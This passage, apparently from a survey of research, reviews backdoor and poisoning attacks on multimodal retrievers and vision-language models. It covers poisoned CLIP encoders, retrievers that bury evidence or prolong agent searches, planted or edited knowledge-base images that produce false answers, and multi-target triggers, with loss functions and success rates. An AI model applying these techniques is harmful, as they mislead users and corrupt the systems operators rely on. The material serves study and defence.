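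Redirecting a model by training only its connector has been partly tested. The BLIP-2 results in *Phantasia* come from this kind of training, and the 68.50% on OK-VQA shows that a connector can make a language model answer a question about colours that the user didn't ask, rather than just produce a fixed phrase. But BLIP-2's connector is one of the more elaborate designs, and information about colours is easy to pass to the language model. It remains unclear whether LLaVA's small two-layer connector could do the same, or whether any connector could redirect a model when the trigger is a sound and the question is about a picture.

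## Poisoned encoders and retrievers that change search results

When a language model retrieves material before answering, a poisoned retriever can cause errors by selecting the wrong material, even if nobody has tampered with the model itself. Search engines, shops that match photographs to products, and other systems that rank stored items by their embeddings have the same weakness.

### Ranking by similarity

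A retriever computes an embedding for every stored item in advance. When a query x arrives, it computes an embedding for the query too, and gives each item d a score:

s(x, d) = cos(f(x), g(d))

Here f encodes queries and g encodes stored items. If someone types a description to find a picture, f is a text encoder and g is an image encoder. The retriever returns the K items with the highest scores.

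Suppose an app uses the photograph of the pedestrian crossing as its query, and embeddings have only three numbers. The photograph's embedding is (1, 0, 0), and all five stored items have embeddings of length 1. The attacker has trained the image encoder so that the sticker on the lamp post adds (0, 0, 1) to the photograph's embedding. With the sticker, the query embedding is (1, 0, 1), which has a length of √2, or about 1.41.

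| Stored item | Embedding | Score without sticker | Score with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page on crossing rules | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Guide to traffic lights | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Bus timetable | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Shoe advertisement | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Photograph of a cat | (0, 0.96, 0.28) | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The advertisement's new score is (0.28 + 0.96) / 1.41 = 0.88, which lifts it from fourth place to first, although the stored items haven't changed. The shift works because the advertisement's third number is large, while the third number of each of the three useful pages is zero. Half the shift, (0, 0, 0.5), would lift the advertisement only to third place, so the size of the shift an attacker needs depends on how well the competing items match the query.

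An attacker might have any of four aims:

- **Promote a chosen item.** Triggered queries move towards one embedding, such as the advertisement's.
- **Promote a class of items.** Triggered queries move towards a region that many items share, such as pictures of shoes. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the system stores.
- **Bury the right evidence.** Triggered queries move away from the useful pages, and it doesn't matter what replaces them.
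- **Prolong the search.** The results never settle the question, so an AI agent keeps searching at the operator's expense.

### Poisoned image search

An early attack on image search used ordinary descriptions as the trigger. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs, adding 125 pairs (0.08% of the data) that matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. An aeroplane then appeared in the first five results for 86.4% of new captions about sheep, compared with 0.8% for the original CLIP. A similar attack on COCO, intended to return pictures of dogs for captions about boats, was weaker. A dog appeared in the first five results for 21.2% of captions, up from 6.4%, and in first place for only 1.2%.

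Yang and colleagues also repeated the sheep attack while training only one encoder. An aeroplane image reached the top five results for 79.2% of captions when they trained the text encoder and for 85.6% when they trained the image encoder. An attacker can therefore change a ranking by altering the embeddings of either the queries or the stored items.

This attack would be easy to notice, because everyone who searches for sheep would see aeroplanes. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger. The attacker pairs pictures of boats with captions about other subjects and adds the trigger to the end of each caption. The trigger is the only thing the captions share, so CLIP's training links it to boats. The word-trigger attack used 20 pictures with five captions each, or 100 poisoned pairs in a training set of about a million.

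A caption usually describes both a subject and a background, and the attack ranks captions higher when the two fit together. For example, "a duck on a pond" would rank above "a duck in a kitchen". To score a caption, the method removes a few words at a time to isolate the background, then measures how close the background's embedding is to the subject's. A text generator then writes more captions based on the best ones.

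The table gives the percentage of triggered queries for which a boat came first. Without an attack, the figure was 0.4%.

| Training data | Trigger | Random captions | Selected and generated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Word | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| CC3M | Sentence | 64.4 | 98.7 |
| YFCC | Word | 50.5 | 70.6 |
| YFCC | Sentence | 67.0 | 79.1 |

The attack worked more than half the time even with random captions, so the basic version takes little skill. But Yao and colleagues tested it on small models that they trained from scratch on a million image-text pairs, while the original CLIP was trained on 400 million.

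An attacker can also put the trigger in a picture. *BadCLIP++* uses a small pattern that covers about 0.5% of the image, and poisons 1,500 of 500,000 training pairs to link the pattern with bananas. Later training on clean data can remove a simpler backdoor. For example, 50 steps of clean fine-tuning cut the top-ten success rate of the sheep attack from 93.6% to 3.2%. To help the backdoor survive such training, *BadCLIP++* adds loss terms that gather the embeddings of triggered images into a tight cluster near the target, and others that keep the model's weights where small changes do little damage to the backdoor.

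The researchers then fine-tuned the poisoned model on COCO with CleanCLIP, a method for removing backdoors. The target still came first for 96.6% of triggered queries. An earlier version of the attack, BadCLIP, reached 58.9%, and none of the 11 other attacks they tested reached 2%.

Several of those 11 attacks had looked nearly perfect in classification. Before the clean fine-tuning, for instance, the small patch from *BadNets* made CLIP choose the target label for 97.0% of images. After CleanCLIP fine-tuning, the patch succeeded 17.1% of the time in classification and 0.4% in retrieval. The fine-tuning therefore seems to explain most of the drop from 97.0% to 0.4%, though retrieval also looks harder to attack. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with one short caption per class, so the attacker's label has to beat only those captions. In a search, the target may have to beat an item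 that matches the query in detail.

### Whether success in classification carries over to search

Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested this directly in a June audit, *Beyond Native Success*. They reproduced five published backdoors in the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, then froze each poisoned model and used it in several kinds of system. Three attacks use an image trigger: BadEncoder, the earlier BadCLIP by Liang and colleagues, and the attack by Carlini and Terzis. ToxicTextCLIP uses a text trigger. The fifth attack, by Bai and colleagues and also called BadCLIP, combines an image trigger with a specially trained prompt.

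The table gives their results in percent. There were ten classes, so guessing would achieve about 10%. The dash marks a test that doesn't apply to the attack, because a system that reads only images can't receive a text trigger.

| Backdoor | Classification using captions | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98 | 99.96 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 99.94 | 99.92 | 0.01 |
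| Carlini and Terzis | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 9.73 | 100.00 | 0.10 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71 | – | 0.09 |

To explain the pattern, Xiang and colleagues swapped encoders between clean and poisoned copies of CLIP. For the first three attacks, a poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder still gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time, while a clean image encoder with a poisoned text encoder gave it about 10% of the time. These backdoors are therefore in the image encoder, which doesn't process typed queries. Bai's attack worked every time with both its prompt and its trigger, but only about 10% of the time with either one alone.

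This also means that the low retrieval figures are weaker evidence than they look. In the audit's separate COCO searches with typed queries, the four attacks that use image triggers did not change how often the target came first, as one would expect if nothing in the query activated them. A search that starts from a triggered photograph could give very different results. *BadCLIP++* reports 58.9% for Liang's BadCLIP, against 0.01% in the audit, although the two papers also used different encoders and training data. The figures are also harder to compare because the audit's definition of its retrieval column allows more than one measure.

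The reproduction of ToxicTextCLIP was also weak. It put a target in the first five results for 7.5% of triggered queries, and for 21.5% in the best of eight settings, whereas Yao and colleagues reported 98.9% for their word trigger. The audit started from OpenAI's fully trained model, whose existing associations may be harder to override than those of a model trained from scratch. Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning captions doesn't give an attacker reliable control of the text encoder, but their results don't rule out that a stronger reproduction would.

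Their own attack, BadTextTower, provides better evidence. It trains only the text encoder, so that a text about cars acts like one about aeroplanes when the trigger is present. One term of its loss is:

max(0, m + cos(u′, u_car) − cos(u′, u_plane))

Here u′ is the embedding of the triggered car text, u_car and u_plane are the embeddings of the ordinary texts, and m is a margin set to 0.05. If u′ has a similarity of 0.90 to the car text and 0.70 to the aeroplane text, the term equals 0.25. The term falls to zero once the similarity to the aeroplane text exceeds the similarity to the car text by at least 0.05. Other terms keep the embeddings of ordinary texts where they were and stop the trigger from matching pictures of anything else.

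Xiang and colleagues tested the trigger in search by running 200 queries about cars over 5,000 COCO images, 250 of which showed aeroplanes. Adding the trigger raised the share of queries with an aeroplane in the first five results from zero to 100%, and the share with one in first place from zero to 52.5%. For one query, the highest-ranked aeroplane rose from rank 886 to rank 1.

They also tested reranking, in which a model reorders a short list that another system has found. Each list had ten images, including one aeroplane, and the trigger raised by 89.0 percentage points the share of lists that ranked the aeroplane first. With the reproduced ToxicTextCLIP, the trigger lowered that share by 2.0 percentage points. In one example, the aeroplane fell from first to third when they added the trigger.

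A poisoned CLIP can also affect which picture is chosen from an unaltered generator's output. In another test, a clean generator made six candidate pictures per request and CLIP picked the best match. The poisoned CLIP with the triggered text picked the aeroplane in all 500 groups, compared with 24.8% for a clean CLIP with the ordinary text.

A comparison of four versions of BadTextTower, each of which trained different parts of CLIP, gives the clearest answer to the audit's main question. In classification, all four succeeded between 98.3% and 99.6% of the time, so a tester who relied on classification would have rated them about equally dangerous. In reranking, three of them raised the aeroplane's share of first places by 99.0, 96.5 and 74.5 percentage points, while the fourth, which trained only the image encoder, raised it by 21.5. The text in this comparison always contained the trigger,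 so a missing trigger can't explain the gap.

### A poisoned retriever over unchanged documents

Research on agents that search repeatedly has gone further with text. All the retriever studies in this part use only text, so they provide no direct evidence about images or audio.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes several earlier backdoors in text retrievers. In BaD-DPR, grammatical errors in a query make the retriever favour passages the attacker has inserted. The attack in *Backdoored Retrievers* makes the retriever return a document containing a prompt injection when a question is about a chosen topic, and TrojanRAG links triggers to malicious passages. These attacks need both a poisoned retriever and the attacker's own text in the collection, unlike attacks that only add text to the collection. The attacker can put any lie or instruction in a planted passage, but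 may be unable to plant one in a collection of, say, a company's official manuals.

In Xu and colleagues' September study, the attacker publishes a poisoned retriever, and the victim uses it to search a trustworthy collection. The attacker can't add, edit or delete documents, so can mislead people only by choosing which genuine documents they see.

The experiments used a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and a collection of Wikipedia passages. In each round, the agent reads what it has found so far, then either answers or writes a new query. The retriever receives that query together with the user's original question, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever in every round, however much the agent's queries change.

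Each attack combines ordinary training on clean questions with a term that rewards the retriever for ranking the wrong passage first. For the attack that buries evidence, this term is:

loss = −Σₜ log [exp(s(xₜ, bₜ)/τ) / Σ_d exp(s(xₜ, d)/τ)]

Here xₜ is the triggered input in round t, bₜ is the passage the attacker wants, and d runs over all the passages in the training batch. The constant τ controls how much differences in score matter. As bₜ's score rises above all the others, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. If bₜ ties with one other passage, the fraction is ½ and that round adds 0.69 to the loss.

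The three attacks differ mainly in how the attacker chooses bₜ. To bury evidence, the attacker picks a passage that the original retriever ranked near the bottom. To promote a chosen item, they use the same document every time. To prolong the search, they pick passages using a second model that estimates how strongly a passage is associated with the agent stopping.

Xu and colleagues measured the damage with F1, which scores the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. They tested two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, with three triggers and 1,000 questions from each of two question sets. When the backdoor buried evidence, F1 was 18.8 to 30.9 points lower with the trigger than without it. On clean questions, F1 stayed within 1.92 points of the original retriever's score. The losses were larger on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, than on TriviaQA,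 where the agent may be able to answer more questions without retrieval.

The attack also reliably promoted a document the attacker chose, a page about a cathedral in Pavia, which appeared in the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. The page also appeared at least once for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions, often enough that someone reading the search logs might notice. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, about as much as when the attack only buried evidence. Most of the harm may therefore come from losing the useful passages, whatever replaces them. But the replacement sometimes seems to supply the wrong answer. In one example, the agent was asked about the US president's helicopter and answered Leonardo da Vinci, whom the cathedral page mentions.

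### Activation by ordinary questions

One of the three triggers was a common English word. Xu and colleagues collected 90 existing questions that already contained it and ran them unchanged. F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the poisoned retrievers than with the original ones. This comparison is fairer than the main test, which didn't check whether inserting a stray word into a question would also confuse a clean retriever, but it uses far fewer questions.

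The word appears in 0.8% of questions in the TriviaQA dataset and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue. At these rates, users of a service that received 10,000 questions a day would unknowingly activate the backdoor 80 to 300 times a day.

Average accuracy would barely reveal the problem. On TriviaQA, a loss of about 15 points on 0.8% of questions lowers the overall score by only about 0.1 points. A tester would have to group questions by the words they contain and compare each group's score with a clean retriever's.

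### Making the agent search for longer

The table shows results for the strongest version of the attack that prolongs the search, averaged over 1,000 questions from each set. "Tokens" is the length of the agent's full record when it stops, including everything it retrieved.

| Question set | Rounds, clean | Rounds, triggered | Increase in tokens | Increase in completion time | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
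| HotpotQA | 2.23 | 3.97 | 81% | 80% | −28.9 points |
| TriviaQA | 1.52 | 2.85 | 87% | 126% | −24.0 points |

The longest triggered search took 33 rounds, but at most six of the 1,000 searches on either set exceeded the agent's context budget. The attack therefore makes searches longer on average but rarely makes them fail. A user would probably notice the worse answers before the delay.

It's less clear how much the special objective adds. The attack that promoted one document also lengthened searches, by 35% on HotpotQA and 58% on TriviaQA with the E5 retriever, although its training didn't aim for that. The weakest version of the search-prolonging attack used passages with relatively high stopping scores, and searches still took 16% to 25% more rounds. An agent that can't find what it needs will often keep looking, so much of the increase may come from withholding evidence. Xu and colleagues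 also trained the versions for different lengths of time and on different numbers of examples, so their results don't separate the effect of the objective from that of withholding evidence.

### Open questions for multimodal retrievers

The image-text studies above tested poisoned encoders on single searches, not inside agents that write their own queries. The main unknown is whether a trigger would last across an agent's searches. An agent that receives the crossing photograph may describe it in words and search for "pedestrian crossing rules red light". That query leaves out the sticker, unless the system also sends the photograph each time. Even for text, Xu and colleagues tested only a system that resends the user's question, so the nearly perfect persistence they found may not hold for agents that send only their latest query.

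A trigger that disappears after one round could still cause later searches to fail. If the first search returns the shoe advertisement, the agent may ignore it and search again, or it may start looking for shoes. An experiment could test this by including the triggered picture only in the first query and checking whether later searches return the right page.

Many queries would also combine a picture with a question, and the method of combining them could weaken the attack. Suppose the system averages the triggered photograph's embedding, (1, 0, 1), with that of a clean question, (1, 0, 0). The result is (1, 0, 0.5), which puts the advertisement third instead of first. The attack would then miss a person who opens only the top result but still reach an assistant that reads the top three. Other systems process the picture and the question together in a single network, which might strengthen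 or suppress the trigger. Xiang and colleagues tested only one small version of CLIP, with separate encoders for images and text, so their audit can't show which is more likely.

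## Poisoned entries in an image-and-text knowledge base

An attacker can also change search results without altering any model, by adding an entry to the knowledge base. Many systems fill their knowledge bases from public websites, so the attacker may only need to edit an encyclopedia page or list a product in an online shop. The attack succeeds only if the retriever selects the entry for the targeted question and the entry changes the answer.

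### The retrieval and generation conditions

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *POISONED-MRAG*, state both requirements formally. In simplified notation, they are:

- Retrieval condition: s(x, p) > s(x, d) for every genuine entry d
- Generation condition: M(x, p) = a

Here x is the user's query, p is the poisoned entry and s is the retriever's similarity score. M is the model that writes the answer, and a is the answer the attacker wants.

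In the earlier search example, the page on crossing rules scored highest for the photograph of the pedestrian crossing, at 0.96. Suppose an attacker adds a page with the embedding (0.98, 0, 0.2), containing the false claim that pedestrians may cross on red. This page scores 0.98 and ranks first, so it meets the retrieval condition. It meets the generation condition if the model, given only this page, generates an instruction to cross.

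When a system reads several entries, the retrieval condition is stricter than necessary, because a false entry ranked third still reaches a model that reads the top three. The generation condition is too weak, because the model may also receive genuine entries that contradict the false one.

The attacker poisons the knowledge base and trains nothing into a model, so this attack isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. Clean copies of the same models would give the same false answer if they searched the same knowledge base. The user's query acts as the trigger, because the system retrieves the false page only when a query is similar enough to it. Researchers differ on what to call such attacks. Liu and colleagues describe AgentPoison, which plants entries in an AI agent's memory or knowledge base, as a backdoor attack, while Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) count it as poisoning in *Benchmarking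 Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

### False pictures with false captions

In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested typed questions about pictures, such as what a tennis player is wearing around her neck. CLIP ranked the stored pictures by their similarity to the question, and LLaVA-1.6 (7B) or Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answer. In some tests, the answering model first reranked CLIP's top five results.

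In the local attack, the attacker adds one entry to the knowledge base for each question. GPT-4o invents a wrong answer and a caption to support it, and an image generator makes a matching picture. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the system's models. On 125 questions from the MultimodalQA dataset, the models gave the attacker's answer between 22.4% and 46.4% of the time.

An attacker who knows the retriever can also adjust the picture to make its embedding more similar to the question's. Without reranking, the retriever then returned the false entry for 88.8% of questions, and LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to 56.8%. Correct answers fell from 59.2% to 11.2%.

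The attack looked weaker on WebQA, another dataset, where the model reads two entries. The retriever returned the false entry for 99.8% of questions, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0%. Ha and colleagues suggest that a genuine entry beside the false one helps the model recover. That can't be the whole explanation, because a genuine entry appeared for only about 22% of the questions. Without the attack, the system answered only 26.0% of questions correctly, so the model may have struggled to give any answer that the scoring would accept.

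In *Poisoned-MRAG*, the user submits a photograph with the question, and the retriever combines their embeddings. The attacker adds five image-text pairs to the knowledge base for each target question. GPT-4o writes a text that leads to the false answer, and the attacker puts the user's question in front of it. In the simpler version, the picture is a copy of the user's photograph. In the second, the attacker starts with a generated picture that fits the false text and adjusts it to resemble the user's query. This adjustment requires access to the retriever.

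Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 questions from each of two collections. The table shows the average share of questions to which the models gave the attacker's answer.

| Collection | Image-text pairs | Copied photograph | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 481,782 | 98% | 90% |
| OVEN | 335,135 | 94% | 86% |

These rates depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The system read three entries and the attacker supplied five, so false entries could fill all three places. The attack that uses a copied photograph also requires the attacker to know exactly which picture the user will submit. That is plausible for a manufacturer's product photograph but not for a picture the user has just taken.

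### Why false captions failed on their own

Ha and colleagues also paired their false captions with pictures they had not adapted to the attack. With blank or unrelated pictures, the retriever never returned the entry, because the initial ranking did not use captions. With the original pictures, it returned the false caption for 43.2% of questions, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer only 4.8% of the time, the same rate as with blank pictures, when it never received the caption. LLaVA apparently relied on the picture, which still showed the right answer.

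False text works better when the picture can't contradict it. In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 801 of their 1,000 InfoSeek questions were about facts a picture doesn't show, such as when a building was constructed. This may be why *Poisoned-MRAG* could put the whole falsehood in the text. Zhang and colleagues also found that malicious text could mislead multimodal systems.

Ha and colleagues conclude that their attack works because it changes the picture and caption together. But they didn't test a false picture with an accurate caption, and later studies show that the picture alone can be enough.

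### Editing one detail in a picture

In *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), the attacker no longer has any control over the text. The attacker takes a genuine photograph that answers a question and edits the detail that determines the answer, such as the colour of a pub's drainpipes. One AI model plans the edit, an image editor carries it out, and the planning model checks whether the edited image supports the false answer.

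The edited photograph is still easy to find because most of it is unchanged. Some systems write a caption for each picture and search the captions. A captioning model that hasn't seen the user's question will often leave out the drainpipes, so the caption stays accurate. The answering model uses that detail only when a user asks about the drainpipes.

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 edited photographs in collections of up to 30,000 everyday pictures. With the largest collections, the attack succeeded 40.16% to 65.40% of the time across six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when a model could answer correctly without retrieval, it gave the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases on average after it was given the edited photograph. Once the model was given the photograph, colour changes succeeded 86.9% of the time and layout changes 53.9%.

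The end-to-end rates exclude the edits that failed the check, about 27% of the total. Counting them as failures would lower the range to roughly 29% to 48%. Liang and colleagues also don't say whether the collections included the unedited photographs. If not, the edited versions competed mainly with unrelated pictures, which would make them easier to retrieve than in an encyclopedia that already has the originals.

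### Crowding out the useful entries

*FAIRP*, from November 2026, doesn't aim for any particular false answer. The attacker takes pictures unrelated to the question and alters their pixels until they outrank the useful entries. The knowledge base then writes an honest caption for each picture. The main term of the loss is:

max(0, b + κ − s)

Here b is the score of the best genuine entry, s is the altered picture's similarity to the query, and κ is a margin of 0.3. The margin makes up for the accurate caption, which lowers the entry's combined score. As a rough example, if b is 0.6, the attacker aims for a picture that scores 0.9. If its caption scores 0.4, the average is 0.65, which still beats the genuine entry's 0.6. Two further terms keep the caption unchanged and make the picture look natural.

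Ju and colleagues added three pictures per question to the full InfoSeek collection and gave four open models the top three retrieved entries. The average attack success rate was 77.6%. This rate counts only questions that a model answered wrongly without retrieval and correctly with it, and one test had only 35 such questions. Over all 1,000 questions, the attack lowered average accuracy from 30.4% to about 17.2%. The models averaged 17.4% without retrieval, so the attack cancelled the benefit of retrieval but did little further damage.

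The attack succeeds more often when altered pictures fill all the retrieved places. In one configuration, a single altered picture always reached the top three, but the attack success rate was only 22.8%. With three altered pictures, it was 95.2%. An attacker would need to supply more pictures if the system also read the fourth and fifth results.

The attacker also needs access to the retriever's image encoder and the captioning model. When Ju and colleagues tried the pictures on other retrievers, a poisoned entry reached the top three for only about 3% of questions.

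### One entry for many questions

Writing separate entries for every question limits how many questions an attacker can target. Ju and colleagues therefore grouped similar questions and aimed each altered picture at the centre of a group. With 75 pictures for 740 questions, the average attack success rate was 51.6%.

The global attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* is meant to corrupt the answers to every question. Five entries optimised against the retriever reduced LLaVA's accuracy on MultimodalQA from 59.2% to 8.8%. Another version uses one entry, optimised against the retriever, the reranker and the answering model to make the system reply "sorry". The paper's headline figure of 0% accuracy comes from this version in one WebQA test, where accuracy was only 22.7% before the attack. The single entry also did not work reliably. When LLaVA did the reranking without captions and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the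 answers, accuracy on MultimodalQA fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%.

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, studied systems that store each page of a document as a picture. Their attacker adds one altered page, either to misinform users on a chosen topic or to make the system refuse every question. The loss is:

loss = 2L_R + L_G

L_R is low when the page's embedding is similar to the embeddings of the target questions and unlike those of other questions. L_G is low when the model gives the attacker's answer to the target questions and correct answers to the rest. In the universal attack, every question is a target.

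The experiments used three retrievers and three open answering models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on a collection of 1,000 pages. The table shows how often each retriever returned the altered page when the attacker knew all the models, with ranges covering the three answering models.

| Retriever | One target question, first place | One target question, top five | All questions, first place | All questions, top five |
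|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |

CLIP is vulnerable to the universal attack because it places pictures and typed questions in separate regions of the embedding space. If an attacker moves one picture into the questions' region, that picture can outrank all the genuine ones. The newer models ColPali and GME leave little gap between the regions, so it is harder to find a point that is closer to every question than the genuine pages are.

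The universal attack also needed knowledge of the models' internals. Pages made by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash never reached the top five, and neither did pages optimised against models other than the target system's. Even when the attacker optimised a page against a group of models that included the target system's, it ranked first for only 7% of questions with CLIP and never with the other two retrievers.

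For a single question, the evidence on attackers without this knowledge is mixed. Gemini's pages came first in 60% to 100% of runs but barely moved the answers towards the attacker's. GPT-5's pages influenced the answers more but came first in only 20% to 40% of runs. The paper describes such attacks as ineffective in its discussion but successful in its conclusion. Each figure comes from only five runs, so neither description is well established.

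### Defences against poisoned entries

Having the model read more entries is only a partial defence. With the edited photographs in *Vis-Poison*, reading three pictures instead of one lowered the attack's success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%. With the altered pages, reading five stopped an attack designed for one, but Shereen and colleagues partly restored the attack on CLIP by optimising the page for five.

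Rewording the user's question usually made little difference, but it reduced ColPali's first-place rate for the single-question attack from 60% to 20% and weakened the version of *Poisoned-MRAG* that generates a new picture. Removing duplicates didn't weaken that version, but it weakened the one that copies the user's photograph.

Filters also missed most of the edited photographs. A forgery detector blocked 3.89% of them. A check of their captions, which can detect little when the caption is true, blocked 22.78%.

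Shereen and colleagues had better results with a second model that judges whether the answer and the retrieved pages are relevant. Two of the three judges they tested approved no more than 3% of attacked responses on average. When the attacker optimised the page against a particular judge, that judge approved at least 79%, but the page didn't work on the others. They conclude that judging doesn't make the system robust, though their results suggest that it would help if the attacker didn't know which judge the operator used.

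Adding correct information may weaken an attack even if the poisoned entries go undetected. In text-only tests by Zhang and colleagues, extra passages containing the right answer cut one attack's success rate from 62% to 11%. The image studies didn't test an equivalent defence.

### Poisoned entries compared with a poisoned retriever

| | Poisoned entry | Poisoned retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A source that the system collects from | The retriever's training data, or a developer who installs the attacker's model |
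| Queries affected | Usually one question or a group of similar ones | Potentially any query that contains the trigger |
| False content | Anything the attacker can put in the entry | Only what the knowledge base already contains |
| Removal | Delete the entry | Replace or repair the retriever, and often recompute the stored embeddings |

For an attacker targeting one topic, poisoning an entry seems easier than poisoning the retriever. Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to modify the retriever in many systems, particularly where it is closed or trusted. Poisoning the retriever suits an attacker who can't predict the questions or add anything to the collection.

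An entry is easy to delete once it is found, and a log of retrieved items would show which entries preceded a false answer. But the entry can return if the system collects the same web page again. Changing the retriever would probably defeat the altered pictures in *FAIRP*, but not a convincing edited photograph, which doesn't depend on one retriever's weaknesses.

Attackers can also combine the two routes, as TrojanRAG does in text systems. BadRDM, a 2025 attack on image generators that retrieve reference pictures, pairs a poisoned retriever with planted images. None of the five image studies above tested this combination for answering questions. The combination could make the retriever return one false entry for every query that contains the trigger, even if the entry resembles none of them. Deleting that entry would stop the false answers, but the backdoor would remain in the retriever,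 and the attacker could exploit it again by planting another entry.

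## Several triggers and several targets in one model

An attacker who replaces one planted entry with another can change what a trigger does while the system is in use. Multi-target backdoors build a similar choice of targets into the model's weights, in one of two ways. The attacker can pick a fixed set of targets before training and tie each one to its own trigger. Alternatively, the attacker can use a trigger generator, a program that turns any target into a trigger, and the poisoned model learns to respond to whatever target the generator encodes.

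A fixed set of triggers might be four stickers for the lamp post in the crossing photograph, each triggering its own false answer. A trigger generator could produce a new sticker for an answer the attacker thought of long after training.

### Origins in image classification

In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers using a fixed set of N target classes, with M triggers for each. Their example is a thief who has to pass as several managers in an office where face recognition opens the doors. A neural network hides each trigger, a grey-scale picture from the target class, inside another image. With five targets and ten triggers per target, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

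In the same year, Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, described a generator:

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

Here x is the image, c is the number of the class the attacker wants, and g is a faint pattern that depends on both. The attacker trains g together with the classifier. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Marksman succeeded 99.9% of the time with 10% of the data poisoned. Giving each class its own patch succeeded only 0.3% of the time, no better than guessing. One likely reason is that splitting the 10% among 200 patches leaves only 0.05% of the data for each. When Doan and colleagues poisoned half the data, the patches succeeded 95.1% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell by 5.2 points, compared with 0.2 for Marksman.

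Poisoning data for some targets can also strengthen the attack on others. In one experiment in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), 100 ImageNet classes had only one poisoned image each. The attack's success rate on those classes rose from almost nothing to over 70% as the researchers added poison for other classes. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) targeted all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with success rates of up to 91.3% and poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, or about two images per class.

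These methods rely on class labels. Hou and colleagues need pictures with the target's label to use as triggers, and Marksman's generator takes a class number as its input. A model that writes free text has no numbered list of possible answers, so a target such as a false sentence about a politician has no class number and no training pictures labeled with it. Researchers attacking multimodal models therefore had to design triggers without labels or replace the labels with something else.

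### Interference and the target confusion rate

A backdoor with several triggers can produce the wrong trigger's target, a failure that isn't possible with a single trigger. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *MTAttack*, call the cause inter-trigger interference and measure it with the target confusion rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces another trigger's target.

Suppose a tester shows a model 100 triggered photographs, 25 for each of four triggers, and sorts the answers.

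| Trigger | Its own target | Another trigger's target | No target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The average attack success rate (ASR) is 60% and the average confusion rate is 30%, but trigger A works 96% of the time and trigger D only 16%. An attacker who needed D would care little about the average. The published results for MTAttack are averages over the triggers, so they don't show whether one trigger was much weaker than the rest.

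With four targets, a model that detects a trigger but can't distinguish it from the others would have an ASR of about 25% and a confusion rate of about 75%. One of the older attacks that Wang, Pang and colleagues adapted came close to this on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It adds a wave pattern to the picture and shifts the wave for each target. Its ASR was 93.0% with one target, 51.1% with two and 27.9% with four. The confusion rate was 45.4% with two targets and 69.4% with four. The model had evidently learned to recognise the wave but not its position.

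### MTAttack: keeping the triggers apart

MTAttack, from November 2025, builds on the observation that a backdoor can work well if the embeddings of triggered images are far from those of clean images, even if they are also far from those of real pictures of the target. The attacker can therefore place each trigger's group of embeddings anywhere away from the clean ones, as long as the groups don't overlap.

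The attacker needs a copy of the vision encoder, which is often public, but not the rest of the model. Using 1,200 clean photographs, they search for all the triggers together. Each trigger is a pattern over the whole picture that changes every colour value by at most 24 on a scale from 0 to 255. Every group, including the clean photographs, has a prototype, a vector that acts as its centre and that the search adjusts along with the triggers. The loss is:

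loss = −Σᵢ log [exp(cos(zᵢ, pᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, pₖ))] + λ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − pᵢ‖²

Here zᵢ is the embedding of a photograph with trigger i, pᵢ is that trigger's prototype, and k runs over all the groups.

The first term separates the groups. Four triggers and the clean photographs make five groups, so an embedding equally similar to all five prototypes adds −log(1/5), or 1.61, to the loss. An embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its own prototype and 0.1 to each of the others adds 1.03. Cosine similarity ignores length, so embeddings that point the same way could still be far apart. The second term gathers each group around its prototype by penalising the squared distance between each embedding and that prototype.

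The attacker chooses the targets only after this search. In the main experiments, these were captions about four public figures. The attacker put each trigger on 800 photographs, paired them with the target caption for that trigger, and added the resulting 3,200 examples to the victim's fine-tuning data. The table shows the ASR and confusion rate, in percent, with four targets on Flickr-30K. VL-Trojan is an earlier attack that also optimises its triggers against an encoder.

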